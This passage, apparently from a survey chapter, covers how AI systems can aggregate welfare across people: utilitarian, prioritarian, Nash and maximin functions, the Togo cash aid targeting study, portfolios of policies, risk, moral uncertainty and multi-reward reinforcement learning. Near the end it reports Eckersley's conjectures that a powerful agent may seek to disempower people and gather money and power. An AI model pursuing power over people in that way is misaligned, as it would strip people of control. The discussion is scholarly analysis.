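It follows that the overall value of a lottery is the sum of each person's expected utility, ΣᵢΣₓ p(x)uᵢ(x). Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is inferred from their choices between lotteries.

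The conditions rule out applying a curve like the square root to each person's utility before adding, as a small example shows. Suppose a safe option gives Ana and Ben a utility of 50 each, while a coin toss gives one of them 100 and the other 4. Both prefer the toss because each expects 52 from it. The toss also has the higher total utility, 104 compared with 100. But the square roots add up to 12 for the toss, however the coin lands, and about 14.1 for the safe option. A planner who maximized the sum of square roots would therefore overrule a unanimous preference, which breaks the third condition.

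The theorem doesn't establish that people count equally. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* presents a version in which each person's utility has its own positive weight. Equal weights require anonymity and a common scale.

In his second argument, Harsanyi reaches the same conclusion using the thought experiment already described, in which people choose between societies without knowing who they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chloe has an expected utility of 53.3 in North, 46.7 in Centre and 40 in South, and so chooses North. Because the chances are equal, maximising expected utility means maximising average utility.

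Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that neither argument is about welfare. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices under risk, and nothing guarantees that they increase linearly with how well a life goes. Suppose all three people are cautious, and their utilities are the logarithms of their welfare. Harsanyi's sum then adds the logarithms of welfare rather than welfare itself. This ranks the options the same way as Nash welfare, so the clinic goes to Centre.

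Greaves replies that the dispute is about what "well-being" means, because there was never a separate, precise scale of welfare that Harsanyi could have got wrong. People can say that one life is better than another, but before decision theory the meaning of the word didn't determine how much better. Choices between lotteries give one way to define the size of these differences, and on that scale the utilitarian claim is definite and, given the conditions, true.

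That may save the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer whose numbers don't come from choices between lotteries. People answering a life-satisfaction survey make no such choices, so anyone who adds up WELLBYs needs a further argument that equal steps on the survey's scale are also equal steps on Harsanyi's.

Peter Diamond objected to the first condition in 1967. Suppose two patients have an equal need for a single kidney. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin. But if it would be equally good for either patient to get the kidney, a planner who follows expected utility theory must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the kidney to the first patient.

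John Broome and others reply that the outcomes should be described more fully. "Gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "gets the kidney through favouritism" are different outcomes, so expected utility theory can rank them differently. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, partly agree but point out that this leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which chances are among the things people can value. Either way, the welfare vector would have to record how the decision was made.

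The theorem also assumes that people agree about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it does not extend to cases where probabilities are uncertain, because respecting unanimous preferences before the outcome is known can then conflict with society's own standards for judging risk.

### Rawls's case for the worst off

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but reached a different answer. The people in his thought experiment have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up in any position. Their choice will govern their whole lives, and they won't risk a decent minimum for the chance of something better. So they judge each arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. Applied directly to welfare, this rule is maximin, and Rawls favours the leximin version to break ties.

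Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin is irrational even for one person's own choices. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi adds that anyone who lived by the rule could never cross a street.

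Rawls also argued on moral grounds that giving Ana's interests priority over Ben's because she would get more out of a resource treats Ben merely as a means, which Kant forbade. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource they never owned doesn't use them as a means, and that if it did, denying Ana something she badly needs in order to give Ben a trivial benefit would use her even more.

The flight example shows that maximin is a bad rule when the probabilities are known, but not that Rawls's parties should assume equal probabilities when they know none. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two veils express different moral ideals, so neither side has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Arrow also questioned Rawls's steps from the veil to maximin. The weakness seems to be that refusing to gamble with a decent minimum supports guaranteeing that minimum,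 but maximin keeps favouring the worst off even after everybody has it. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin not compelling, but adds that the plain sum is only one of many functions that morality might require.

Rawls also intended maximin only for a society's basic institutions, and he measured people's positions mainly by goods such as income and opportunities. A designer who relies on Rawls's defence to justify using maximin in a program that makes thousands of separate decisions has to explain why it applies to those decisions.

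### Where each function goes wrong

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in great pain, during a match that millions of people are watching. Rescuing the technician means interrupting the broadcast. Suppose rescue makes the difference between a welfare of 70 and one of 5, and the viewers, who are also at 70, would each lose a thousandth of a point. The table gives the audience size at which each function leaves the technician there:

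| Function | Viewers needed |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 65,000 |
| Nash welfare | About 185,000 |
| Isoelastic, ρ = 2 | About 910,000 |
| Isoelastic, ρ = 3 | About 6.8 million |
| Maximin | No number is enough |

Raising ρ only increases the number of people needed to reach this result. Many people think maximin is right here and that no audience could be large enough, but this is hard to reconcile with other common preferences. Most people would rather spare ten people a loss of 60 than one person a loss of 65, and a hundred people a loss of 55 than ten a loss of 60. If every such step is right and the ranking is consistent, the chain ends with a vast number of trivial losses outweighing one terrible one. A designer has to reject a step, put up with inconsistent rankings, or accept that some number of trivial losses outweighs a terrible one.

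Maximin has the opposite problem, since a small gain for the worst-off person can outweigh large losses to many others. Suppose a treatment would raise one person from 10 to 11, but funding it would lower a thousand others from 90 to 12. The treatment is an improvement under maximin because the lowest level rises, and it still would be if a million others lost as much. Under the sum, it is a net loss of 77,999. It is also a loss under an isoelastic function unless ρ is above about 39, far higher than the values ordinarily used. This is a strong argument for a finite ρ over maximin, since a very large ρ still gives enormous priority to the worst off.

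One of Harsanyi's best-known examples against maximin works only under some measures of welfare. A doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says maximin gives the dose to the patient with cancer because that patient is less fortunate. But if welfare means remaining years of life, whoever goes without the dose has zero, so maximin ranks the two choices equally. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing how long the treated patient would live, which favors the healthy patient. Harsanyi's conclusion follows only if the patient with cancer is worse off whoever gets the dose, as could be the case under a measure such as welfare over a whole life.

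A different problem, *levelling down*, affects scores that penalise inequality directly. One such score is average welfare minus the gap between the best off and the worst off. South scores 40. A site that gave Ana 90, Ben 60 and Chloe 41 would score 14.7 and lose, although all three would be better off there. None of the functions in this section has this problem, because they all rank an option higher if it is better for everyone. Maximin comes closest, since lowering Ana and Ben to Chloe's level would not change its score.

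Levelling down is a practical risk in machine learning. If a regulator requires a diagnostic tool to be equally accurate for two groups, its developer can comply by making it less accurate for the group it served better. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* argues more generally that fairness constraints can equalise benefits but can't express how much benefit there is.

Nash welfare multiplies everyone's welfare together, so if one person has a welfare of 0 under every option, every product is 0 and the function can't rank the options, whatever happens to everyone else. Just above zero, it gives tiny gains enormous weight, since moving someone from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as moving someone else from 45 to 90. Below zero, its rankings make no sense, because two negative values multiply to a positive one. Two people at −10 and a third at 50 give a product of 5,000, while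 two at 5 and a third at 50 give only 1,250.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore assume that no treatment or other action has a negative expected reward, and say that p-means in general need this assumption. They also design the early phase of their learning algorithm to stop the geometric mean from collapsing. Half of the early trials gather information, and the other half use a mix of actions whose expected reward is at least a fixed fraction of the best available.

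A cruder fix is to add a constant to everyone's welfare, but the size of the constant can change which option scores higher. Suppose one option gives two people welfare of 0 and 80, and another gives them 2 and 30. Adding 1 to each number makes the products 81 and 93, which favours the second option. Adding 10 makes them 900 and 480, which favours the first.

### Cash aid in Togo

A cash programme in Togo is a real example of an isoelastic function in use. The government launched Novissi in April 2020 to send mobile payments to people who had lost work in the pandemic. The programme first covered informal workers around the capital, then expanded with the charity GiveDirectly to the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative areas. It had enough money for about 29% of the people who signed up there, and no register of household incomes.

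Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped to design the extension, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They surveyed phone subscribers about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from phone records, such as how often people called at night and where they called from. The programme paid the subscribers the model ranked as poorest.

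The researchers then compared this method with others. The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each one would have missed, in the actual rural programme and in a simulated national one:

| Method | Rural | National |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
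| Agricultural workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, as at the launch | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Household survey that predicts consumption | Not tested | 37% |

These error rates treat every missed person alike, whether they are destitute or just under the line. To capture the difference, Aiken and colleagues also computed total welfare as

U = Σ(yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)

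where yᵢ is a person's consumption, bᵢ is the payment they receive, which may be nothing, and ρ is 3. At that setting, an extra dollar counts eight times as much for someone who consumes half as much.

The researchers fixed the budget at the programme's own level, about US$4 million for 154,238 registrants, or $25.93 each. For each method, they varied the share of registrants paid from 0% to 100% and looked for the share that produced the highest welfare. Paying 29% of registrants, for example, works out at about $89 per recipient. Paying more people makes each payment smaller and sends more of the money to those who need it less, while paying fewer makes each payment larger, and each extra dollar matters less to a recipient than the last.

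In the rural programme, the phone method produced the most welfare. In the national simulation, it did about as well as choosing by area or by an index of household possessions, even though the index missed only 46% of the poorest. Every method beat equal payments to everyone, provided the programme chose the right share of people to pay. So the case for the phone method is strong for the programme Togo ran, where better data didn't exist, but weak for a national one.

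The formula has two readings. Aiken and colleagues present it as a utilitarian sum in which each person's utility rises more slowly as they consume more. A prioritarian who treated consumption as welfare would write the same formula. The distinction matters if a designer first converts money into welfare with ρ = 3 and then applies a prioritarian function to the result. That gives the poor priority twice, once because money does more for them and once because they are badly off. A designer might want both, but they are separate judgments.

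The choice of function can change the design of a programme. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) models a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, first with a step function based on the poverty line and then with an isoelastic function. Both functions favour the poor, but they lead to opposite conclusions about how to divide the budget. The isoelastic function rewards finer distinctions between households on both sides of the line, so the planner does better, for the same total cost, by spending more on data and less on the programme's capacity.

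The Togo figures use a value of 3 for ρ, which comes from an earlier study of anti-poverty programmes, not from anyone's considered view of how much priority the poorest Togolese should get. The rural survey didn't measure consumption, so the researchers estimated it from 12 facts about each household, which explain about 48% of the variation in consumption. They also found that when the model and phone records were about 18 months out of date, the method lost almost all of its accuracy advantage over choosing recipients by area.

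The most serious gap is that the welfare vector covers only people with phones, because only they could receive the money. No value of ρ can therefore give priority to people without phones. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone, compared with 33% of women.

### Offering a few policies instead of one

If people can't agree on p, a system could show decision-makers what different values of p would lead to. Kim and colleagues do this for *policies*, which are rules that tell a system what to do in each situation. They look for a small *portfolio* of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p from minus infinity to 1. A policy is nearly optimal if its p-mean is at least α times the best achievable, where α is a fraction such as 0.9 that the user sets.

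The algorithm starts at the egalitarian end:

1. It computes the best policy for p₀ = −ln N/ln(1/α), where N is the number of people or groups. At that point the p-mean is never more than 1/α times the lowest welfare level, so the same policy is good enough for every lower p, including maximin.
2. It searches for a higher value of p up to which this policy stays within α of the best, repeatedly halving the interval it is searching.
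3. It computes the best policy at that new value, adds it to the portfolio and repeats until it reaches p = 1.

The search can cover infinitely many values of p because a policy's p-mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at the bottom of an interval of p values is at least α times the best possible score at the top, the policy also achieves at least α times the best possible score at every value in between.

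Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ/ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of people, N. The algorithm has to solve more optimisation problems as N grows, but the increase is very slow because it depends on N only through ln ln N. Rewards have to be strictly positive, for the same reason that Nash welfare breaks down when a reward is zero.

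They tested the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a simulated disaster, and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers and has a limited number of health workers to phone them. In each case, the algorithm chose from a set of policies trained in advance. The scores below are for the worst p in the range, as a fraction of the best achievable:

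| | Policies | Problems solved | Portfolio | Same number of random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health calls | 1 | 2 | 0.924 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 2 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.545 |
| Health calls | 7 | 69 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Disaster aid | 2 | 9 | 0.904 | 0.568 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 43 | 0.998 | 0.609 |
| Taxi | 3 | 44 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 8 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The advantage is smaller against the best policies for randomly chosen values of p, which is a fairer comparison. With two policies, choosing p at random reached 0.941 for health calls and 0.890 for disaster aid. Kim and colleagues also offer a version of their algorithm that needs less computation because it solves only one problem per policy. With four policies for disaster aid, this version reached 0.921 after solving 4 problems, while the full algorithm reached 0.998 after solving 43.

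The taxi's 0.87 is below the 0.9 that the algorithm was supposed to guarantee. The proof assumes that each optimisation finds the true best policy, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm didn't. "Best achievable" means the best among the policies already trained, so a portfolio can't include a compromise that nobody trained.

The portfolio also depends on the user's choice of α. In the clinic case with α at 0.9, it contains all three sites, because South is good enough for p up to about −0.2, Centre from there to about 0.87, and North above that. With α at 0.75, South alone is enough, because its score of 40 is three quarters of North's 53.3. The clinic's managers would then see only one recommendation, although the choice between South and North makes a difference of 50 points to Ana and 30 to Chloe.

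## Scoring when outcomes or ethical theories are uncertain

An option with uncertain results has several possible welfare vectors. A designer can judge people's prospects before chance has played out (*ex ante*) by averaging each person's welfare over the possibilities and then applying the welfare function to those averages. Or the designer can judge the results themselves (*ex post*) by applying the function to each possible result and then averaging the scores.

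Suppose one option tosses a coin that leaves either Ana or Ben with a welfare of 10 and the other with 0, while a second option gives each of them 4 for certain:

| Function | Coin toss | 4 each | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare, ex ante | 5 × 5 = 25 | 16 | The toss |
| Nash welfare, ex post | 0 | 16 | 4 each |
| Maximin, ex ante | 5 | 4 | The toss |
| Maximin, ex post | 0 | 4 | 4 each |
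| Utilitarian sum, either way | 10 | 8 | The toss |

If a welfare function simply adds up people's welfare, averaging over possible outcomes before or after adding gives the same score, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the function favours the worse off, the order can change which option scores highest.

### Fair chances or fair results

Ana and Ben both prefer the toss, but an ex post score contradicts their preference, as the sum of square roots did in the earlier example. Diamond's kidney case gives another reason to judge prospects, because a fair chance seems to be worth something even to the person who loses. Bradley and Stefánsson extend this point to any indivisible good that two people have an equal claim to.

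But prospects leave something out too. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, compares three lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wins outright | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 0 |
| One of them wins | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1 |
| Both win or both lose | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

Intuitively, the third lottery is better than the second, and the second is better than the first. An ex ante score rates the last two equally, because each person has an even chance of getting 1 in both. An ex post score rates the first two equally, because one person always ends up with 1 and the other with 0. The expected sum is the same for all three.

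The economist Peter Hammond objected that a planner who prefers tossing a coin would never stop. Once the coin has landed in Ana's favour, giving her the prize looks the same as choosing her outright, so another toss would again seem fairer. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that the planner can take the earlier toss into account and stop.

Fleurbaey defends judging results with a thought experiment. Suppose a device that awards a prize already has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ana's, using the device amounts to giving Ana the prize, and an impartial planner should judge this the same way if the name is Ben's. Making the name unreadable therefore doesn't change the planner's judgment. A coin is such a device, since its starting conditions determine how it lands. The planner doesn't know who will win, but knows that one person will win and one will lose, and an impartial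 planner doesn't need to know more. This argument assumes that only the final distribution matters, which Diamond denied.

Under Fleurbaey's own rule, the planner finds the *equal-equivalent* of each possible result, which is the welfare level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it, and scores the option by the average of these levels. Under Nash welfare the equal-equivalent is the geometric mean, so a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) scores 3 and ranks below giving both people 4 for certain. Apart from two technical conditions, the rule follows from two requirements. The score must fit the judgments of a planner who could foresee the result, and it must follow expected welfare whenever everyone would be equally well off in every possible result.

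The second requirement rules out an easy programming mistake. The product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms all give the same ranking when outcomes are known, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose Ana and Ben will either both have 10 or both have 2, with even chances, so each expects 6. A program that averages products rates this gamble as highly as a guaranteed 7.2 each, so it would choose the gamble over a guaranteed 7 each, which both people prefer. A program that averages logarithms rates the gamble at about 4.5 each, so it would choose a guaranteed 5 each instead. A program that averages geometric means rates it at 6 each, which matches what Ana and Ben expect.

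Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that Fleurbaey's rule still ranks the first two lotteries equally. Fleurbaey suggests two ways to account for fair chances. One is to count hope as part of a person's life, so that someone who had an even chance and lost has fared better than someone who never had a chance. Ranking the lotteries by the worst-off person's whole life then gives the intuitive order. The other is to value the coin toss because it guards against favouritism. Some economists instead combine an ex ante score with an ex post one. Mongin and Pivato report Fleurbaey's later objection that this combination can have the faults of both, overruling a preference that everyone shares or choosing an option whose result is worse whatever happens.

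Judging options by their results can also lead to choosing ones that risk larger disasters. Suppose two people are at risk, and three options each have an expected death toll of one. In the first, exactly one person dies. In the second, each person has an independent 50% chance of dying, so the chances of no deaths, one death and two deaths are 25%, 50% and 25%. In the third, there is a 50% chance that both die and a 50% chance that neither does. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that anyone who scores outcomes by the number of deaths, ranks options by their average score and prefers the second option to the first must also prefer the third to the second. This is because each step moves 50 percentage points of probability away from one death and splits them equally between no deaths and two. Fleurbaey suspects that the common wish to avoid catastrophes may rest on an illusion, but accepts it in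 some cases, such as when killing a whole population would also prevent later generations from existing.

### When a system decides repeatedly

Luck tends to even out if a system makes the same choice many times for the same people. After n coin tosses, the expected product of Ana's and Ben's total welfare is 25n(n − 1), while taking 4 each every time gives 16n². The certain option scores higher after one round (16 to 0) and two (64 to 50), but tossing scores higher after three (150 to 144), and its lead grows after that. A program that scores each decision separately ex post will refuse every toss, while one that scores total welfare over three or more rounds will accept them. The designer therefore has to decide how long a period each score should cover.

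This only helps people who are affected by more than one decision. A liver allocation scheme makes many decisions, but a patient who dies waiting doesn't benefit from later ones.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, take the ex ante approach and apply a generalised Gini function to the parties' expected totals. They argue that averaging the function over results cannot ensure fairness because the function is non-linear. Non-linearity explains why the two methods differ, but doesn't show which is fairer. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, their measure gives the coin toss 5 and the certain option 4, although every toss leaves somebody with nothing. Their system also keeps a running total of what each party has received and uses it to adjust the choices of an agent that somebody else has already trained. A system needs such a record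 to even out actual totals, although a coin toss can equalise expected totals without one.

### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, and so far everyone has agreed that the coin is fair. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, a planner generally cannot follow expected utility theory and also respect every preference they share. The planner's score uses one probability for each event, but adding up people's expected utilities multiplies Ana's utility by Ana's probability and Ben's by Ben's. No single probability can replace both for every option.

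Some shared preferences may not deserve respect. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one person (here called Ana) thinks an event is 60% likely, and another (Ben) thinks it is 40% likely. A bet gives Ana 20 and costs Ben 10 if the event happens, and does the reverse if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 8, so both want the bet, but only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their conflict of interest. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. This bet raises total welfare by 10 either way. If the loser lost 25 instead, each would still expect to gain 2, but the total would be certain to fall by 5.

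Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed respecting shared preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Their planner adds up people's utilities and uses a weighted average of their probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show that averaging can ignore evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both initially assign three possibilities probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Ana then learns that the third is false, and Ben learns that the first is false. Together they know enough to conclude that the second is true, but the average of their new probabilities gives it only 4%. A system should therefore combine the evidence behind people's forecasts when it can get that evidence.

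Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the shared preferences but drop fixed weights. They call a policy efficient if no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another, judged by each person's own beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. Giving it all to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green gives each an expected 27, so both prefer that policy.

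They prove that an efficient agent must judge each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20. If each had been only 60% sure, giving Alice the whole cake would score 18, so the robot would split it.

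The shift compounds with each observation. If Bob's beliefs give each observation half the probability that Alice's do, ten observations leave Alice with 1,024 times Bob's weight.

The cake policy is a case of spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob can't both be right, and the policy always produces a total of 30 when splitting would produce 40. The theorem also assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell add that such deals depend on the loser honouring them after the bet is settled. One use they have in mind is persuading nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own, where a policy that looks better to every side could help. Such a policy is much harder to defend in a public service, because Chloe's need for the clinic is no smaller if she wrongly expected the road to the southern site to stay open.

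### Doubt about which theory is right

A designer may also be unsure which welfare function is right, or whether welfare is all that matters. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats such doubt much like doubt about facts. Each theory has a *credence*, Cᵢ, the probability that it is correct, and gives each option a *choiceworthiness*, Wᵢ(a), which measures how strongly the theory supports that option. When the theories are comparable, the best option is the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness, ΣCᵢWᵢ(a).

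In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend this rule against two simpler ones. "My Favorite Theory" follows whichever theory is most probable, and "My Favorite Option" picks the option most likely to be right. Suppose the clinic's designer has 55% credence in the utilitarian sum and 45% in maximin. Both simpler rules pick North, and would do so however bad North was under maximin.

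Expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account, but the result depends on how the designer writes the two theories down:

| Numbers used for the sum and for maximin | North | Centre | South | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, lowest welfare | 92.5 | 90.5 | 84 | North |
| Average welfare, lowest welfare | 33.8 | 39.2 | 40 | South |
| Both scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.45 | Centre |
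| Both scaled to equal variance | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.19 | Centre |

Total and average welfare express the same theory here, yet switching between them changes the chosen clinic site from North to South. An improbable theory can also determine the decision if the scores it assigns are large enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

Voting among theories avoids the need for a shared unit. For theories such as leximin that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues favour the Borda rule, which gives an option a point for each option it beats and weights the points by credence in the theory. Applied to the sum and maximin in the clinic case, the rule gives North 1.1 points, Centre 1.0 and South 0.9. These points don't reflect that Centre is much closer to South than to North under maximin. For theories that measure differences between options but share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues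 favour rescaling each theory's scores to have equal variance.

Nick Bostrom proposed another method, the *moral parliament*, in 2009. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain. They can concede a decision that matters little to them in return for support on one that matters more. This allows compromise and takes account of the stakes, but a programmer still has to specify how the delegates bargain, and different procedures can give different results.

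### Trolley problems for learning agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) turns two forms of voting into algorithms. In *Nash voting*, which is unrelated to Nash welfare, a separate learner represents each theory. Every learner gets the same budget of votes to use for or against actions, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted vote. *Variance voting* rules out tactical voting. It estimates how good each action is in the long run according to each theory, rescales the estimates so that every theory's have the same spread across the situations the agent meets, and adds them up, weighted by credence.

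They tested Nash voting and variance voting in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can switch it to a track where it will hit one. The utilitarian scores count everyone harmed, while the duty-based scores count only people the agent actively harms. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won regardless of X, because each theory's learner spent its whole voting budget on the one decision. When the agent faced two such cases in a row without knowing the second value of X, the learners saved votes if the first X was small, so X began to affect which theory won. Under variance voting, X affected the result in both the single and the repeated cases.

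A second test added a middle option:

| | Push a man onto the track | Switch to a track with 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Duty-based score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never selected switching, because the stronger theory's top-ranked option always won. Variance voting selected it when the credences were close. If this were the agent's only situation, with X at 10 and equal credences, switching would score 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27.

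A third test exposed the weakness of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the first problem, which scores −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the duty-based one. Neither theory would ever choose this action, but adding it often changed the agent's decision from switching to doing nothing. With X at 10 and no other situations, utilitarianism needs a credence above 50% to win without the doomsday action and about 77% with it. The extreme option stretches the utilitarian scale so far that the difference between one victim and ten almost disappears. Adding West to the clinic's list caused the same kind of problem. Deleting options that every theory rejects would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend that to harder cases. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

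The researchers supplied every score, so the agents didn't have to recognise harm, and the experiments mainly test the voting rules. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a learner under Nash voting might steer the agent into situations that force the other learners to use up their votes, but they didn't test this.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, presents a method for planning sequences of actions under several theories at once. For each possible outcome, the method checks whether, in hindsight, another plan would have been easier to defend. Baum and Slavkovik point out that a designer can also be unsure which features of a situation matter, or how good an option must be to count as permissible. But their formula for combining theories adds the theories' values directly, so it needs the common scale that Ecoffet and Lehman doubt exists.

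### The case against a single objective

Some of the hardest moral doubts concern choices that change who exists. One of the impossibility proofs mentioned earlier, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, runs roughly as follows, with one condition behind each step. Start with ten people at a welfare of 80, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad:

1. Raise the ten to 81 and add a huge number of people at 1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse.
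2. Put everyone in this larger population at 2 instead. If enough of them were at 1, the more equal population is no worse.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better.
4. Ten people at 80 are at least as good as any number of people at 3, whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three steps make the huge population better than the original ten people, which contradicts the fourth.

Eckersley (2019) concludes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single fixed objective. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the contradiction if the trained model still ranks every pair of outcomes.

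Eckersley proposes two kinds of uncertain objective. The first is a partial ranking, which Korinek and Balwit also suggest as a fallback. It must leave at least two steps of the cycle unranked, because if only one were unranked, the other steps together would imply its ranking. The second kind gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any complete ranking violates the condition behind at least one step of the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n steps, at least one condition must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25% for the four-step cycle here.

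A system with uncertain objectives still has to act. It could take the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley admits that no strategy is ideal and any of them will sometimes violate the conditions, if only by failing to act.

Some philosophers would give up one of the conditions. Michael Huemer, for example, defends the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a view into a system while people disagree so much. That disagreement is a good reason for caution, but if the system defers to a supervisor, the supervisor still has to make the choice.

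Partial rankings can also lead a system, over a series of choices, to an option worse than one it gave up. Suppose it can't rank North against South, or North against a version of South in which everyone has one point less. If it swaps freely between unranked options, it can go from South to North and then to the worse version of South. To avoid this, it would have to remember that it had already given up South.

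A designer who assigns probabilities to ethical theories and also considers how much better each outcome might be under them is again using expected choiceworthiness, which produces a single score. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that this method tends to favour total welfare, or a critical-level version of it, when populations are large. Suppose a designer has 95% credence in average welfare and 5% in total welfare, and treats a point of one as equal to a point of the other. A population of 175 people with a welfare of 12 each then scores higher than ten people with 80 each, although the ten score much higher on the more probable theory.

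Eckersley's conclusion is also broader than the theorem. If the same people exist whatever the system does, the isoelastic function meets all four conditions used earlier to compare welfare functions, so the clinic's designer can use a single objective without contradiction. Eckersley expects similar clashes between other aims, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results about fair predictions. Those results make the expectation reasonable but don't prove it for every high-stakes system.

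The paper ends with two conjectures that Eckersley does not prove. The first is that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that a powerful agent that is uncertain of its objective will leave others alone unless they threaten a wide range of objectives. The second looks doubtful because money and power help with almost any objective, so an agent that is unsure of its goals could still have reason to take them from other people.

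## Making an agent act on the score

An agent that makes a single decision can score each option and take the highest, with some rule for ties. It can also accept any option that is good enough, which philosophers call satisficing. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) describes an agent that accepts any outcome that meets its minimum standard on every value it cares about. In the paper's example, the standards are 1 on the first value and 2 on the second, so the agent rejects an outcome rated (2, 1) and accepts outcomes rated (2, 2), (3, 2) and (1, 3). Satisficing is less demanding than maximising, but it gives the agent no reason to choose (3, 2) over (2, 2), although (3, 2) is better on the first value and equal on the second.

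Most agents make a series of decisions, and each action affects what they can do later. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy that maximizes its total reward. Standard methods rely on Bellman's principle that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. The agent can ignore past rewards because they add the same amount to every continuation.

### Sums and products over time

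To serve several people, a designer can replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one per person. If the welfare function is a weighted sum, the agent can still learn in the ordinary way, using the weighted sum of the rewards at each step as its reward. This works because adding up these weighted sums over all steps gives the same total as adding up each person's rewards first and then taking the weighted sum.

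A product doesn't split up like this. Suppose an agent can serve either Ana or Ben at each of two steps, and being served is worth 1. The best plan serves each of them once, for a Nash welfare of 1 × 1 = 1. But each step benefits only one person, so an agent rewarded with the product of each step's benefits would get 0 every time and learn nothing. The right second action also depends on the first, and an agent that sees the same two people waiting at both steps can't tell whom it has already served.

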